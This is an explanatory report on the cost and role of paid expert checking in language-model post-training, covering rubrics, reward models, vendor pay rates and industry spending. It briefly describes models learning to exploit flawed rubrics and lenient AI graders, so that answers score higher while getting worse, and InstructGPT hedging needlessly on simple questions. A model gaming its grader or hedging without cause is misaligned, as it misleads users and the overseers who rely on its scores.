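# Paying for expert verification hours in frontier post-training

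## What experts are paid to check when a model is trained

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, is trained in two broad stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next word across very large bodies of text. Post-training then makes it useful, accurate and well behaved. Anthropic (2026), which makes Claude, writes that Claude Sonnet 5.5 "underwent substantial post-training" to make it an effective assistant.

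Paid workers produce much of the material for this stage. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic's list of data sources for the Claude 4 models, which includes "data-labeling services and paid contractors". A growing number of these contractors are physicians, lawyers, physicists and other specialists. AI laboratories hire them mostly through data vendors, which are companies that recruit experts and sell their work. Specialists' time is expensive, and checking difficult material carefully takes a lot of it, so how much checking goes into a model depends on money and on the supply of qualified people.

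### One question, followed through training

Suppose a 72-year-old woman takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and has advanced kidney disease. A clinic has just prescribed her trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic, for a bladder infection, and she asks a chatbot whether she can take both drugs. She should speak to the prescriber first. The antibiotic slows the liver's breakdown of warfarin, so her blood will clot less readily and she may bleed.

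The pre-training text almost certainly contains these facts. But a model that has only been pre-trained just continues text, so it might follow her question with another patient's question, or with a confidently worded paragraph in the style of a bad website. Laboratories change this with human judgement, which can enter training in three ways.

A physician can write the answer the model should give. Researchers call this a demonstration, and they train the model to reproduce it along with thousands of others. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used demonstrations to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 13,000 prompts (the texts the model has to answer). Because the model learns to copy the demonstrations, it also learns any mistakes in them, such as a physician's error about dosage.

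A physician can also read two answers from the model and pick the better one. One answer tells the woman to ring the clinic before her first dose, the other to take both drugs and watch for bruises. The physician writes nothing, and the choice goes into training a second model. This is the reward model, which learns from human judgements to predict the score a person would give. For each pair, Ouyang and colleagues adjusted it to reduce the quantity

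−log σ( r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer) )

where r is the reward model's score and σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. Equal scores mean a predicted 50% chance that a person prefers the first answer, and a lead of two points means 88%. To get more from each reading, the researchers had people rank four to nine answers at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. They then used the reward model for reinforcement learning, training by trial and score: the main model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. That last stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. People's judgement reached it only through the reward model and the model's earlier training.

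The third way is to write a task. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at laboratories and at startups in this trade for the research group Epoch AI. They define a task as a prompt together with a grader that determines how far the model met the objective. The model attempts each task many times, and each attempt is called a rollout. If the task is to repair a program, the grader can be a test that runs the code. The warfarin question has no such test, so an expert writes a rubric, which is a list of criteria, often weighted, for scoring the answer. In training, the scorer is usually an AI grader, a language model that scores answers with or without a rubric.

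Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tried this on medical and scientific questions at the vendor Scale AI. They sampled 16 rollouts per prompt and had an AI grader mark them. In one version the grader decides yes or no on each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the weight of them all:

reward = (sum of weights of criteria met) / (sum of all weights)

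One set of rubrics gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and "pitfalls", errors that the answer should avoid, 0.9. A language model wrote these rubrics from reference answers. Experts can also write them, at greater cost. Good criteria are narrow. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) includes drafting rules that require each item to have a yes-or-no answer and to name actual values. For example, an item should give the patient's creatinine as 0.9 mg/dL instead of only requiring a mention of creatinine. For safety-critical decisions, one item has to check that the answer doesn't make a dangerous recommendation.

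An invented rubric for the warfarin question, using Gunjal and colleagues' weights, might look like this. Answer A is thorough, but it suggests switching to nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic that works poorly and can build up to harmful levels in people with advanced kidney disease. Answer B is shorter and avoids this mistake.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the antibiotic strengthens warfarin and raises the risk of bleeding | 1.0 | met | met |
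| Tells her to call the prescriber before the first dose | 1.0 | met | met |
| Recommends a clotting test within days if she takes both | 0.7 | met | met |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | 0.7 | met | not met |
| Explains that the antibiotic slows the breakdown of warfarin | 0.3 | met | not met |
| Avoids a substitute that is unsafe with her kidney disease | 0.9 | not met | met |
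| **Reward** | 4.6 in all | 3.7 / 4.6 = 0.80 | 3.6 / 4.6 = 0.78 |

The dangerous answer, A, scores slightly higher because its bad advice loses 0.9 points, while B's two lesser omissions lose 1.0 in total. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) describes the general weakness that when a laboratory adds up points, quite different patterns of success and failure can earn the same reward. The expert therefore has to get the weights right as well as the medicine.

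Small gaps like this one matter because of how training uses the scores. Gunjal and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares a task's rollouts and makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If every rollout gets the same score, the model learns nothing from the task, which is why several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts.

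### Producing and verifying

Experts do two jobs when a model is trained. They produce data by writing prompts, answers and rubrics, and they verify by checking that data, or the model's own answers, for errors. An hour of production adds an item to the training set, while an hour of verification makes an existing item less likely to be wrong.

The same people often write example answers and judge the model's answers. The contractors who wrote InstructGPT's demonstrations also ranked its answers and carried out the main evaluations of the finished models. In an article that 科技迷M published in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a journalist who interviewed more than 30 workers found the work split into more roles. Some workers write rubrics, others grade the rubrics, and others score chatbot answers against them or write the ideal answer that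 a rubric describes.

Experts who verify answers can also produce new material. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians who have reviewed over 700,000 example answers from the company's models, and whose comments become new rubrics. In a separate comparison, OpenAI had physicians write answers to health questions, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and had a different panel judge those answers against the models'. The physicians' work on *PhysicianBench* (2026), a benchmark of 100 tasks for measuring models, was closer to pure verification. Eleven physicians reviewed the tasks over several rounds, comparing the text before and after each proposed edit and approving or rejecting the edit with a reason.

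Spending figures rarely separate the two jobs because the price of a finished task includes the hours spent verifying it. For example, if the model fails on every rollout, the task may be very hard or it may be impossible. One founder told Barber and Denain that the way to find out is a "blind solve", in which a second expert attempts the task without help. That expert is verifying the task, but the laboratory doesn't pay for those hours separately. Barber and Denain also count the vendors' quality control as part of what their customers are buying.

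### From crowdwork to specialists

In 2022 the work needed few credentials. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelancing site Upwork and through Scale AI. It chose them with a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they could spot harmful or sensitive content, and it generally told them to skip items that required expertise they lacked. The contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. OpenAI paid only one person to judge most comparisons, "for cost reasons" (Ouyang and colleagues), so money already limited the checking when the checkers were generalists.

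The method worked well for general helpfulness. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. It worked less well where an answer could look good without being good. Gunjal and colleagues note that reward models trained on comparisons tend to base their scores on length, formatting and the quirks of the people who did the comparing. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) adds that a single score is hard to interpret and hides differences among the several qualities a good answer needs.

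Mathematics and programming offered a way around this, because a program can check the result. OpenAI trained its o1 model on such problems, and laboratories have since tried to extend the approach to work that no program can check, mainly by using rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues tested rubric training on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written rubrics. They found that a model trained with rubrics scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on an AI grader's overall mark out of ten.

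Specialists were brought in because they know what belongs in such a rubric. Vendors such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, now also sell tasks and the simulated software in which a model carries them out. The workers in 科技迷M's article described teams of lawyers, consultants or bankers who role-play a company for days and create a hundred or more documents, so that another team can give the model hard problems set in that company.

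The older kind of work continues alongside it. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, reproduces a passage from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.8 that lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) as jobs for outside workers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's human feedback platforms in eleven months, or about 2,700 per person. The total includes both specialists and non-specialists, and an exchange may not involve checking anything.

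### Why the depth of a check matters

A reader in a hurry would probably pass Answer A because it is fluent, warns of bleeding and tells the woman to contact her prescriber. To find the flaw, someone has to notice her kidney disease, look up how the body clears nitrofurantoin, and connect the two. This is a deep check, in which a qualified person tests the substance of an answer by recalculating, reading sources or running code. The depth of checking is the amount of qualified time, and the tools, used on one item.

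Suppose the physician who wrote the rubric had ten minutes less and never thought of the kidneys, so the last criterion was missing. Answer A would then score 3.7 out of 3.7, and Answer B would score 2.7 out of 3.7, or 0.73. Answer A, the dangerous one, would clearly beat Answer B instead of nearly tying with it, and training would make answers like A more common.

A missed flaw spreads in this way when it tends to appear alongside something the grader rewards. Training would not reinforce a flaw that appeared equally often in high-scoring and low-scoring rollouts. But thorough answers, which collect more points, are also likely to suggest a substitute drug. Ouyang and colleagues suspected a mild case of this in InstructGPT. They had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain matters, and the model ended up hedging on simple questions. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a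 pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result.

Lenient AI graders make this worse. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that they give credit for a criterion even when the answer lacks the required information, and that correcting one such mistake can move a rollout from the favoured to the disfavoured side of its group. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training against a medical rubric lowered the appropriateness of the model's answers by 28.9 points. An expert with enough time can catch such errors.

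How much time an expert gets depends on the price of an hour, the hours each item takes, the number of items and the number of people qualified to check them. A laboratory that wants N items checked for t hours each needs N × t hours. Its budget must cover the price of those hours, and the qualified people must together have that many hours available.

OpenAI's 260 physicians completed 700,000 reviews, or about 2,700 each if they shared the work equally and the network stayed the same size. OpenAI does not state how long a review takes. At five minutes per review, each physician would have spent about 225 hours, or less than six weeks of full-time work. At an hour per review, each would have spent about sixteen months working full-time.

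## What an hour of expert time costs

When a laboratory buys an expert's hour through a vendor, the vendor keeps part of the money. The rates that vendors advertise to workers are public, but the laboratory pays more than those rates, and its price has to be worked out.

### From advert to invoice

Mercor is the vendor whose business is easiest to follow. Three 19-year-olds founded the San Francisco company in 2023, and it began by matching overseas engineers with technology companies. According to 科技迷M, it changed its business after many AI developers asked it to find professionals who could produce training data.

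A typical listing, Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, offers $50 to $60 an hour for 10 to 20 hours a week. Applicants submit a résumé, talk to an AI interviewer for three minutes and complete a short paid assessment. Mercor's staff review the interviews (Angelo, 2026, *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills,’*). Successful applicants become independent contractors and write research questions, answers and evaluation materials for an unnamed "leading AI lab". Mercor can extend, shorten or end the project.

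科技迷M describes the experience of Katya (a pseudonym), a former freelance journalist who had lost a marketing career to automation. She found Mercor through an advert for copywriting at $45 an hour and up, and an AI called Melvin interviewed her about her résumé. The offer came weeks later and required a contract, a background check and monitoring software on her computer. She joined several hundred people who were writing questions for a chatbot, with ideal answers and rubrics. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Managers referred to the laboratory only as "the client". Mercor paused the project two days after she started and then cancelled it. Its next offer came on a Sunday evening, and the introductory video call was 45 minutes after she signed.

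*When you go from $2 million a month* (Brazeal and Shimozawa, 2026) describes Mercor's payment and billing system from inside the company. Mercor tracks the work, prices it, pays contractors weekly and invoices laboratories under contracts with varied billing terms. It pays for some work by the hour and some by the completed task, and it adds bonuses. Project leads have sometimes forgotten a bonus or mistyped the amount because they recorded finished tasks in spreadsheets and issued the bonuses by hand.

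Under per-task pay, an expert's hourly rate depends on how fast they work. If a vendor pays $90 for a task that it expects to take an hour, an expert who spends ninety minutes on it earns $60 an hour.

### Advertised rates in late 2026

The job board AITraining.jobs collects listings from the vendors' own sites every hour. Its *AI Training Rate Card* drew on 3,988 open roles that stated an hourly rate on 4 December 2026. The median for mathematics and science was $90 an hour among roles open to US residents. The median for this work was $114 at AfterQuery, $105 at IXO, $100 at Alignerr, $90 at micro1, $75 at Handshake AI and $37 at Invisible.

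The gap was much wider in the category that covers law, medicine and finance. There the vendors' medians for US-open roles ran from $24 at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. The site also compares vendors within single fields:

| Field | Highest vendor median | Lowest vendor median | Vendors compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
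| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

In October 2026, recruiters advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed-matter physics (the study of solids and liquids), and $120 for software engineers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour*. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) credits the same figures to Bloomberg.

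Most specialist listings advertise lower rates. In July Mercor offered financial advisers $90 to $150 an hour, according to InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026). In December it offered a mineral-exploration geophysicist $80 to $90, according to AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert*. Mercor's own guide, *AI Trainer Salary*, puts average pay for expert-level work at $75 to $200. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* gives a median of $50 across 3,262 advertised rates for specialist and non-specialist work.

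These are advertised rates. A median of listings counts each listing once, whether the vendor hires one person through it or five hundred, and a rate of "up to" $400 may go to very few people. An advert also doesn't guarantee any hours. EconoTimes cautions that the listings don't establish how common specialist assignments are or how steadily contractors can find paid work.

### What contractors are known to receive

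Deel, which handles contracts and payroll for other businesses, provides better evidence. Its *State of Global Hiring Report* uses contracts that were active on its platform in 2025, so the rates are ones that companies and workers had agreed on. *Teaching AI to think* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that about 30% of people who train AI earned $15 to $20 an hour, 19% earned $50 to $75, and 6% earned $100 or more.

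In the United States the median was $50 an hour for men and $30 for women, a gap Cunningham attributes to men and women working in different specialisms. The overall US median must therefore lie between $30 and $50. That is no higher than the $50 median in the late-2026 adverts, although the two figures cover different years, countries and mixes of work.

The staffing company HireArt bases its pay figures on a survey of active workers, job postings and its own records. Briefly's *AI model training needs are changing* reports HireArt's 2025 figures as $12.50 to $15.50 an hour for entry-level generalists in the US and $60 to over $180 for top medical experts. The upper figure matches Handshake AI's advertised median for medicine, so some physicians probably receive what the better vendors advertise.

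Mercor's website gave average pay of $86 an hour in January 2026, according to Angelo, and EconoTimes reports an average of $110 for October. In May, Brazeal and Shimozawa wrote that Mercor was paying over $14 million a week to more than 30,000 active contractors. That is about $470 per contractor a week, which would buy about five and a half hours of work at $86 an hour.

By August the company was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). If it paid that much seven days a week, contractors received an average of about $930 a week, or eight and a half hours' pay at $110 an hour. Either the typical contractor works about one day a week or less, or the stated averages are higher than actual pay. Hours also vary widely, as Angelo found that some contractors log 10 hours a week and others 40 or more.

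An annual income calculated from an hourly rate can be badly misleading because few projects last a year. Full-time work at $90 an hour would bring in $187,200 a year. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a television writer describes expecting 20 hours a week for two months on one project and getting 10 hours a week for two weeks before it closed without notice.

### From the expert's pay to the laboratory's price

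The best available figure for the vendor's share comes from Mercor, whose contractors receive about two-thirds of its revenue, according to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* ("The AI 'data factory' behind OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly took in 4.16 billion yuan in half a year, more than in all of last year"). The article summarises a report by the technology publication The Information on Mercor's financial documents.

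The price per hour is the expert's pay divided by the share of revenue that goes to experts:

price per hour = pay per hour ÷ share paid to experts

$90 ÷ (2/3) = $135

So the laboratory pays about 1.5 times the wage. The vendor's $45 has to cover recruiting, project managers, software and profit.

The two-thirds figure is consistent with Mercor's own account of its payments. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* puts Mercor's revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026. Two-thirds of that is $409 million, or about $2.3 million a day. Brazeal and Shimozawa wrote in May that the company was paying out "over $2 million every day".

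The calculations in later sections use a price of $135 per hour. A laboratory would pay this for a mathematics or science specialist at the median advertised rate, hired through a vendor that keeps a third. Other experts cost more. At Handshake AI's median of $180, a physician's hour would cost the laboratory $270. Giving the physician in the warfarin example ten more minutes, in which they might have thought of the kidneys, would cost $45. An attorney paid $400 an hour would cost the laboratory $600.

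The multiplier of 1.5 is one company's average, so the multiplier for a particular contract could be quite different. It is also the ratio of revenue to all contractor payments, including bonuses, so if bonuses are a large part of those payments, a laboratory pays more than 1.5 times the advertised base rate. The $135 excludes the time the laboratory's own staff must spend specifying the work and inspecting what arrives.

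Mercor's share has also been rising. Its gross margin, the part of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, 茄子 reports. The company forecasts 46% for 2027 and 56% for 2030. Its first client paid $500 a week for a developer, and Mercor kept roughly 30%, according to Contrary Research. If contractor pay were the only direct cost, an expert paid $90 an hour would cost a laboratory $123 an hour at the 2025 margin, $167 at the margin forecast for 2027 and $205 at that for 2030.

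But Mercor could reach those margins without raising prices. If laboratories kept paying $135 an hour, the expert's pay would fall to $73 in 2027 and $59 in 2030. Mercor could also sell more products that need fewer expert hours. In July 2026 it bought Deeptune, a startup that builds simulated software in which models practise tasks. A higher margin from such products would be weak evidence about the price of an expert hour.

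### How the rates compare with other earnings

The natural comparison for an expert's hourly rate is what they could earn elsewhere. MobiusEngine Jobs' *AI jobs post a median $170,500 a year* cites the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which put software developers' median pay at $135,980 in May 2025. Over a standard year of 2,080 hours, that is about $65 an hour. The top tenth earned more than $214,670, or about $103 an hour.

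Median annual pay in May 2024 was about $151,000 for lawyers and about $166,000 for physicists, according to the Bureau. For physicians, it gave only a lower bound of $239,200. The table shows these salaries converted to hourly pay in the same way, beside the highest vendor median in each field.

| Field | Highest vendor median | Median US wage per hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | $180 | at least $115 | at most 1.6 |
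| Law | $141 | $73 | 1.9 |
| Physics (vendor rate for all mathematics and science) | $114 | $80 | 1.4 |
| Software | $110 | $65 | 1.7 |

The better vendors pay well above an ordinary salary, but part of the premium replaces benefits. Mercor's contractors get no employer health insurance and typically no paid leave, according to Built In. If benefits and employer taxes add 40% to a salary, the premium shrinks to about 40% in law, 20% in software, at most 12% in medicine and almost nothing in physics. An expert with a full-time job that provides insurance doesn't need a second set of benefits, so the simple ratios in the table are a better guide for evening work.

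Universities pay junior physics researchers far less than the national median for physicists. A postdoctoral researcher on $65,000 a year earns about $31 an hour, so the median advertised rate of $90 is nearly triple their usual pay. That rate may be too low to persuade a senior physicist in industry to give up an evening.

Most vendor rates are well below what lawyers and physicians bill clients. American lawyers commonly charge $300 to $400 an hour, and physicians often charge several hundred dollars an hour to review medical records for lawsuits, which is close to the work of a deep check. But a billing rate also has to cover an office, staff, insurance and unbilled hours. Suppose a lawyer charges $350 an hour, works 2,000 hours a year, bills half of them and spends 40% of the income on overheads. The lawyer keeps $210,000, or $105 for each hour worked.

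IXO's $141 is a clear gain for this lawyer if the hour would otherwise be empty, but if a client would have filled it, the lawyer gives up $350 of income while the rent stays the same. Vendors can therefore buy professionals' spare hours quite cheaply, but they have to pay something like the October rate of $400 to take a busy lawyer away from clients.

### What a high rate signals

Rates might be high because few people can do the work, because the work is hard, or because experts have well-paid alternatives. The table gives some support to the last explanation, since the top vendor rate in each field is between 1.4 and 1.9 times the ordinary wage there, even though wages differ a lot between fields. Difficulty would not obviously explain why a physician's hour costs so much more than a mathematician's, since checking a proof can be as demanding as checking a treatment plan. However, the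 comparison covers only four fields and uses only the best-paying vendor in each.

Scarcity seems to affect pay within fields. The condensed-matter listings reached $170, while Mercor's geophysicist was to get $80 to $90, even though mining companies generally pay better than physics departments. A likely reason is that some laboratory wanted condensed-matter problems that month and the vendor had few people who could write them. The geophysics role was also open in most countries, which widened the pool of applicants.

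Some contractors earn more than they could elsewhere. In Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026), one says they will never make as much money again. A vendor could have paid this person less if it only had to match their other options. The extra pay presumably reflects how badly a laboratory wanted the work, and perhaps compensates for secret, irregular jobs that can end without warning.

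None of this shows that a higher rate leads to more careful checking. A laboratory that pays an attorney $600 an hour gets someone who could find a subtle legal error, but whether the attorney finds it depends on how many answers they have to check in that hour.

### Who accepts a low rate

A practising American lawyer or physician would earn far less than usual at $24 an hour. Most people who accept such rates have worse alternatives. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time workers with side jobs, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who cannot find work. Katya took her first project while she was unemployed and looking for somewhere to live.

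Vendors can use this to lower pay. Wilkins's *Short Changed* describes companies such as Mercor scrapping thousands of contracts and restarting the work at much lower rates. One worker who stayed explained, "We needed to have the guaranteed income, even if it's demoralizing."

As a laboratory lowers its hourly rate, it loses people in active practice first, and they are the ones most likely to know, for instance, that a guideline changed in the spring. Workers who accept a low rate can still be qualified. A lawyer who lost a job last month knows as much law as before, and may check more patiently than a partner fitting in an hour between clients.

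### Why the same field has such different rates

Part of the spread in pay comes from how AITraining.jobs groups roles. Its category for law, medicine and finance also includes many other kinds of expert, such as the geophysicist. It also lists medicine and nursing under one heading, so one vendor's median may be for specialists and another's for nurses or medical students.

Location explains more of the gap. When AITraining.jobs includes roles in all countries, the highest rate in this category is 25 times the lowest, up from 12.5 times. Welo Data pays $12 an hour and Surge AI pays $300, partly because they hire in different countries. The Deel contracts range from $15 an hour for annotators in the Philippines to $100 for physicians in the United States. Singapore and New Zealand have the highest medians in the Asia-Pacific region on Deel's platform, at only $25.20 an hour, according to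 Tech Edition's *AI trainers emerge as fastest growing cross border role in global hiring*.

Comparing only roles that US residents can apply for does not entirely remove this effect. Such a role may also be open to applicants in India or Kenya, and the vendor can then set the rate for the cheapest place where it finds enough qualified people. A US licence requirement would prevent that, which may be one reason some medical and legal work stays expensive.

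The vendors' shares probably differ as well. If a laboratory pays $135, a vendor that keeps a third can advertise $90, while one that keeps half can advertise $67.50. This could explain a modest gap but not a 12.5-fold one. If two vendors charged the same price and the first passed on all of it, the second would have to keep 92% to produce a gap that large.

The remaining differences in rates come from the work itself. Vendors selling finished rubrics and vendors selling ratings of tone can both advertise for lawyers, but the first need people who can write rubrics and the second need people who can read a conversation and choose a number. Advertised rates of $24 and $300 may therefore be for work on different products, and a laboratory that moved its legal checking from the more expensive vendor to the cheaper one could not expect the same check for 8% of the price.

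## How much laboratories spend on expert work

Laboratories rarely publish what they spend on expert work, so the best evidence is the revenue of the vendors that sell it. Their reported revenues add up to roughly $5 billion a year, and estimates for the whole industry run from $7 billion to over $10 billion. Even the highest estimate is small compared with what the same laboratories spend on computing.

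### Adding up the vendors

Mercor's revenue is the best documented. According to The Information, Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build on. That is about $559 million from customers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The half-year total was 70% higher than Mercor's revenue for the whole of 2025, which implies that it earned about $360 million that year.

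The larger numbers in the press are usually annualized revenue, typically one recent month multiplied by twelve. Mercor's reached $2 billion in June, and the company expected it to reach $2.8 billion by the end of the year, 茄子 reports. Mercor's payments to contractors support the June figure. If these payments are two-thirds of revenue, the $4 million a day paid in August implies revenue of about $2.2 billion a year, and the $14 million a week paid in May implies only $1.1 billion. The business roughly doubled in three months, so an annualized figure from the spring is a poor guide to revenue in the autumn.

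Handshake has grown even faster. It ran a job site for students for its first decade, then began selling expert work to laboratories in early 2025. *Feeding the machine* (Dzieza and Field, 2025), an article in The Verge, put the new business's annualized revenue at over $150 million that November. Revenue was $550 million by January 2026 and nearly $1 billion later that year, according to The Information.

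Surge and Scale were the largest vendors before this boom. In 2024 Surge reportedly took in more than $1 billion and Scale $870 million. *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) puts Surge's 2025 revenue at $1.4 billion. Scale expected $2 billion for 2025, but that June Meta took a 49% stake in it and rival laboratories moved their business elsewhere, though some later came back. Scale told The Verge that its data business was bringing in "nine figures", or less than $1 billion. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Scale laid off dozens of people from the team that serves the leading laboratories.

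Two smaller vendors, micro1 and Ooak, have each reported about $100 million in annualized revenue, micro1 in July 2025 and Ooak in December 2026. Ooak licenses companies' internal data and builds simulated offices where models are trained (Shao, 2026, *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue*). Much of what a laboratory pays Ooak is therefore not for expert hours.

The latest revenue figures for Mercor, Surge, Handshake, micro1 and Ooak add up to about $4.6 billion a year. Scale's data business adds between $0.1 billion and $1 billion. The total mixes calendar-year figures with annualized monthly ones, and some of the money comes from customers other than laboratories.

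### Seven billion or ten?

In *A Stargate for Data* (2026), the AI researcher Will DePue estimates that laboratories spend roughly $7 billion a year with vendors, excluding data they produce themselves. The estimate fits the reported revenues fairly well, leaving between $1.4 billion and $2.3 billion for vendors such as Turing, Invisible and Labelbox, and for any growth at Surge since 2025.

*Feeding the machine* gives a higher figure for an earlier year. It cites investors and industry insiders who said that laboratories were spending over $10 billion in 2025, most of it from about five companies. The article calls these rough estimates and says that no good statistics exist. Because spending has grown, the 2026 estimate should be higher than the 2025 one.

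Part of the gap may come from what each estimate includes. DePue counts only spending on vendors, while the insiders may also have counted data licences, experts hired directly by laboratories, and the laboratories' own staff. The insiders may also have counted some work twice by adding up vendors' revenues. In early 2024, for example, Scale asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers to produce training data for Scale's customers. A laboratory's payment for one of these engineers would appear in Scale's revenue, and the part Scale passed on to Mercor would also appear in Mercor's.

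The vendors' own figures for 2025 fall well short of $10 billion. Mercor took in about $360 million and Surge $1.4 billion. Even if Scale reached the $2 billion it hoped for and Handshake and micro1 earned their late-2025 rates all year, the five vendors would have taken in about $4 billion in total. The other $6 billion would have had to come from smaller vendors and the laboratories' own operations. DePue's $7 billion is therefore the better estimate of what laboratories pay vendors, although DePue doesn't explain how the figure was reached.

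Vendor revenue will also become a poorer guide to laboratories' spending. Mercor expects foundation-model companies to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, as it sells more to banks and other large businesses that want to test and adapt models.

### From dollars to hours

Mercor's figures are detailed enough to convert into hours. At $86 an hour, the average that Mercor gave in January 2026, the contractors' $409 million share of the half-year's revenue pays for

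$409 million ÷ $86 ≈ 4.8 million hours

in six months. Mercor's network contains more than five million experts, according to Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, but only around 30,000 of them work in a given week, as beSpacific reports. Spread over 30,000 people and 26 weeks, 4.8 million hours is about six hours a week each. The same amount of work would occupy about 4,600 people full-time.

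The total number of hours depends heavily on the average hourly rate, and the available averages come from different months. *Inside the meteoric rise of Mercor* gives $95, which lowers the total to 4.3 million hours. The October average of $110 lowers it to 3.7 million. If contractors earned $50 on average, the total would be 8.2 million, or more than ten hours a week per contractor. Bonuses lower the total, since money paid as bonuses buys no additional hours.

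If laboratories across the industry spent all of DePue's $7 billion on expert hours at $135 each, they would get about 52 million hours a year, the full-time work of 25,000 people. The true number of specialist hours is lower because the $7 billion also pays for licensed data, simulated software and generalists. Generalists' hours are cheaper, so the total for specialists and generalists together could be more than 52 million.

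Only some of these hours go into checking. Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* describes a mathematics platform on which other mathematicians must approve every question and answer. Half the tasks are reviews of other people's questions, which pay $25 an hour, compared with $50 for writing questions. If half of Mercor's tasks were also reviews, and a review took as long as writing a new item, about 2.4 million of its 4.8 million hours would have been spent on checking. Reviews are probably quicker, so they would take up less than half of the hours.

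The mathematics platform also pays nothing for a question that the model answers quickly, even if the mathematician spent an hour on it. Estimates based on payments omit these unpaid hours.

### Two comparisons with compute

An AI laboratory's main expense is compute, the processing power used to develop and run models. Published comparisons reach opposite conclusions about whether expert data costs more than compute, and the answer depends on which compute is counted.

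Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, added up the 2024 revenues of major data vendors, including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox. They divided the total by the reported training compute costs of six models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Data cost 3.1 times as much as compute. Since Surge and Scale alone took in about $1.9 billion, the six training runs must have cost very roughly $600 million together.

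The comparison uses a broad measure of spending on data and a narrow measure of spending on compute. The vendors' revenue covers a year's work for all their customers, including some who weren't training language models. The compute figure covers only each model's final training run, as Zhu and Kang state in their footnotes. It leaves out earlier experiments, building data centres, and the cost of running the finished model for users.

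Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while compute costs grew 1.3-fold. The 88-fold figure can't be the growth in the industry's total spending, because that would mean all the vendors together took in only about $20 million in 2023, when Scale alone was already organising very large numbers of workers. Zhu and Kang attribute the figure largely to Mercor, which grew from almost nothing, so it may be an average of individual companies' growth rates.

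Spending on compute exceeds payments to vendors when all of a company's compute is counted, as Epoch AI does. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer*. If Anthropic kept up its third-quarter pace for a year, the two companies together would spend about $90 billion a year, or 13 times what DePue estimates the whole industry pays vendors.

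| Data spending | Compute spending | Data : compute |
|---|---|---|
| Major vendors' revenue in 2024 | Final training runs of six models | 3.1 : 1 |
| All vendors, 2026 ($7 billion a year) | All compute at Anthropic and OpenAI ($90 billion a year) | 1 : 13 |
| One-fifth of all vendors, 2026 ($1.4 billion a year) | All compute at Anthropic ($40 billion a year) | 1 : 29 |

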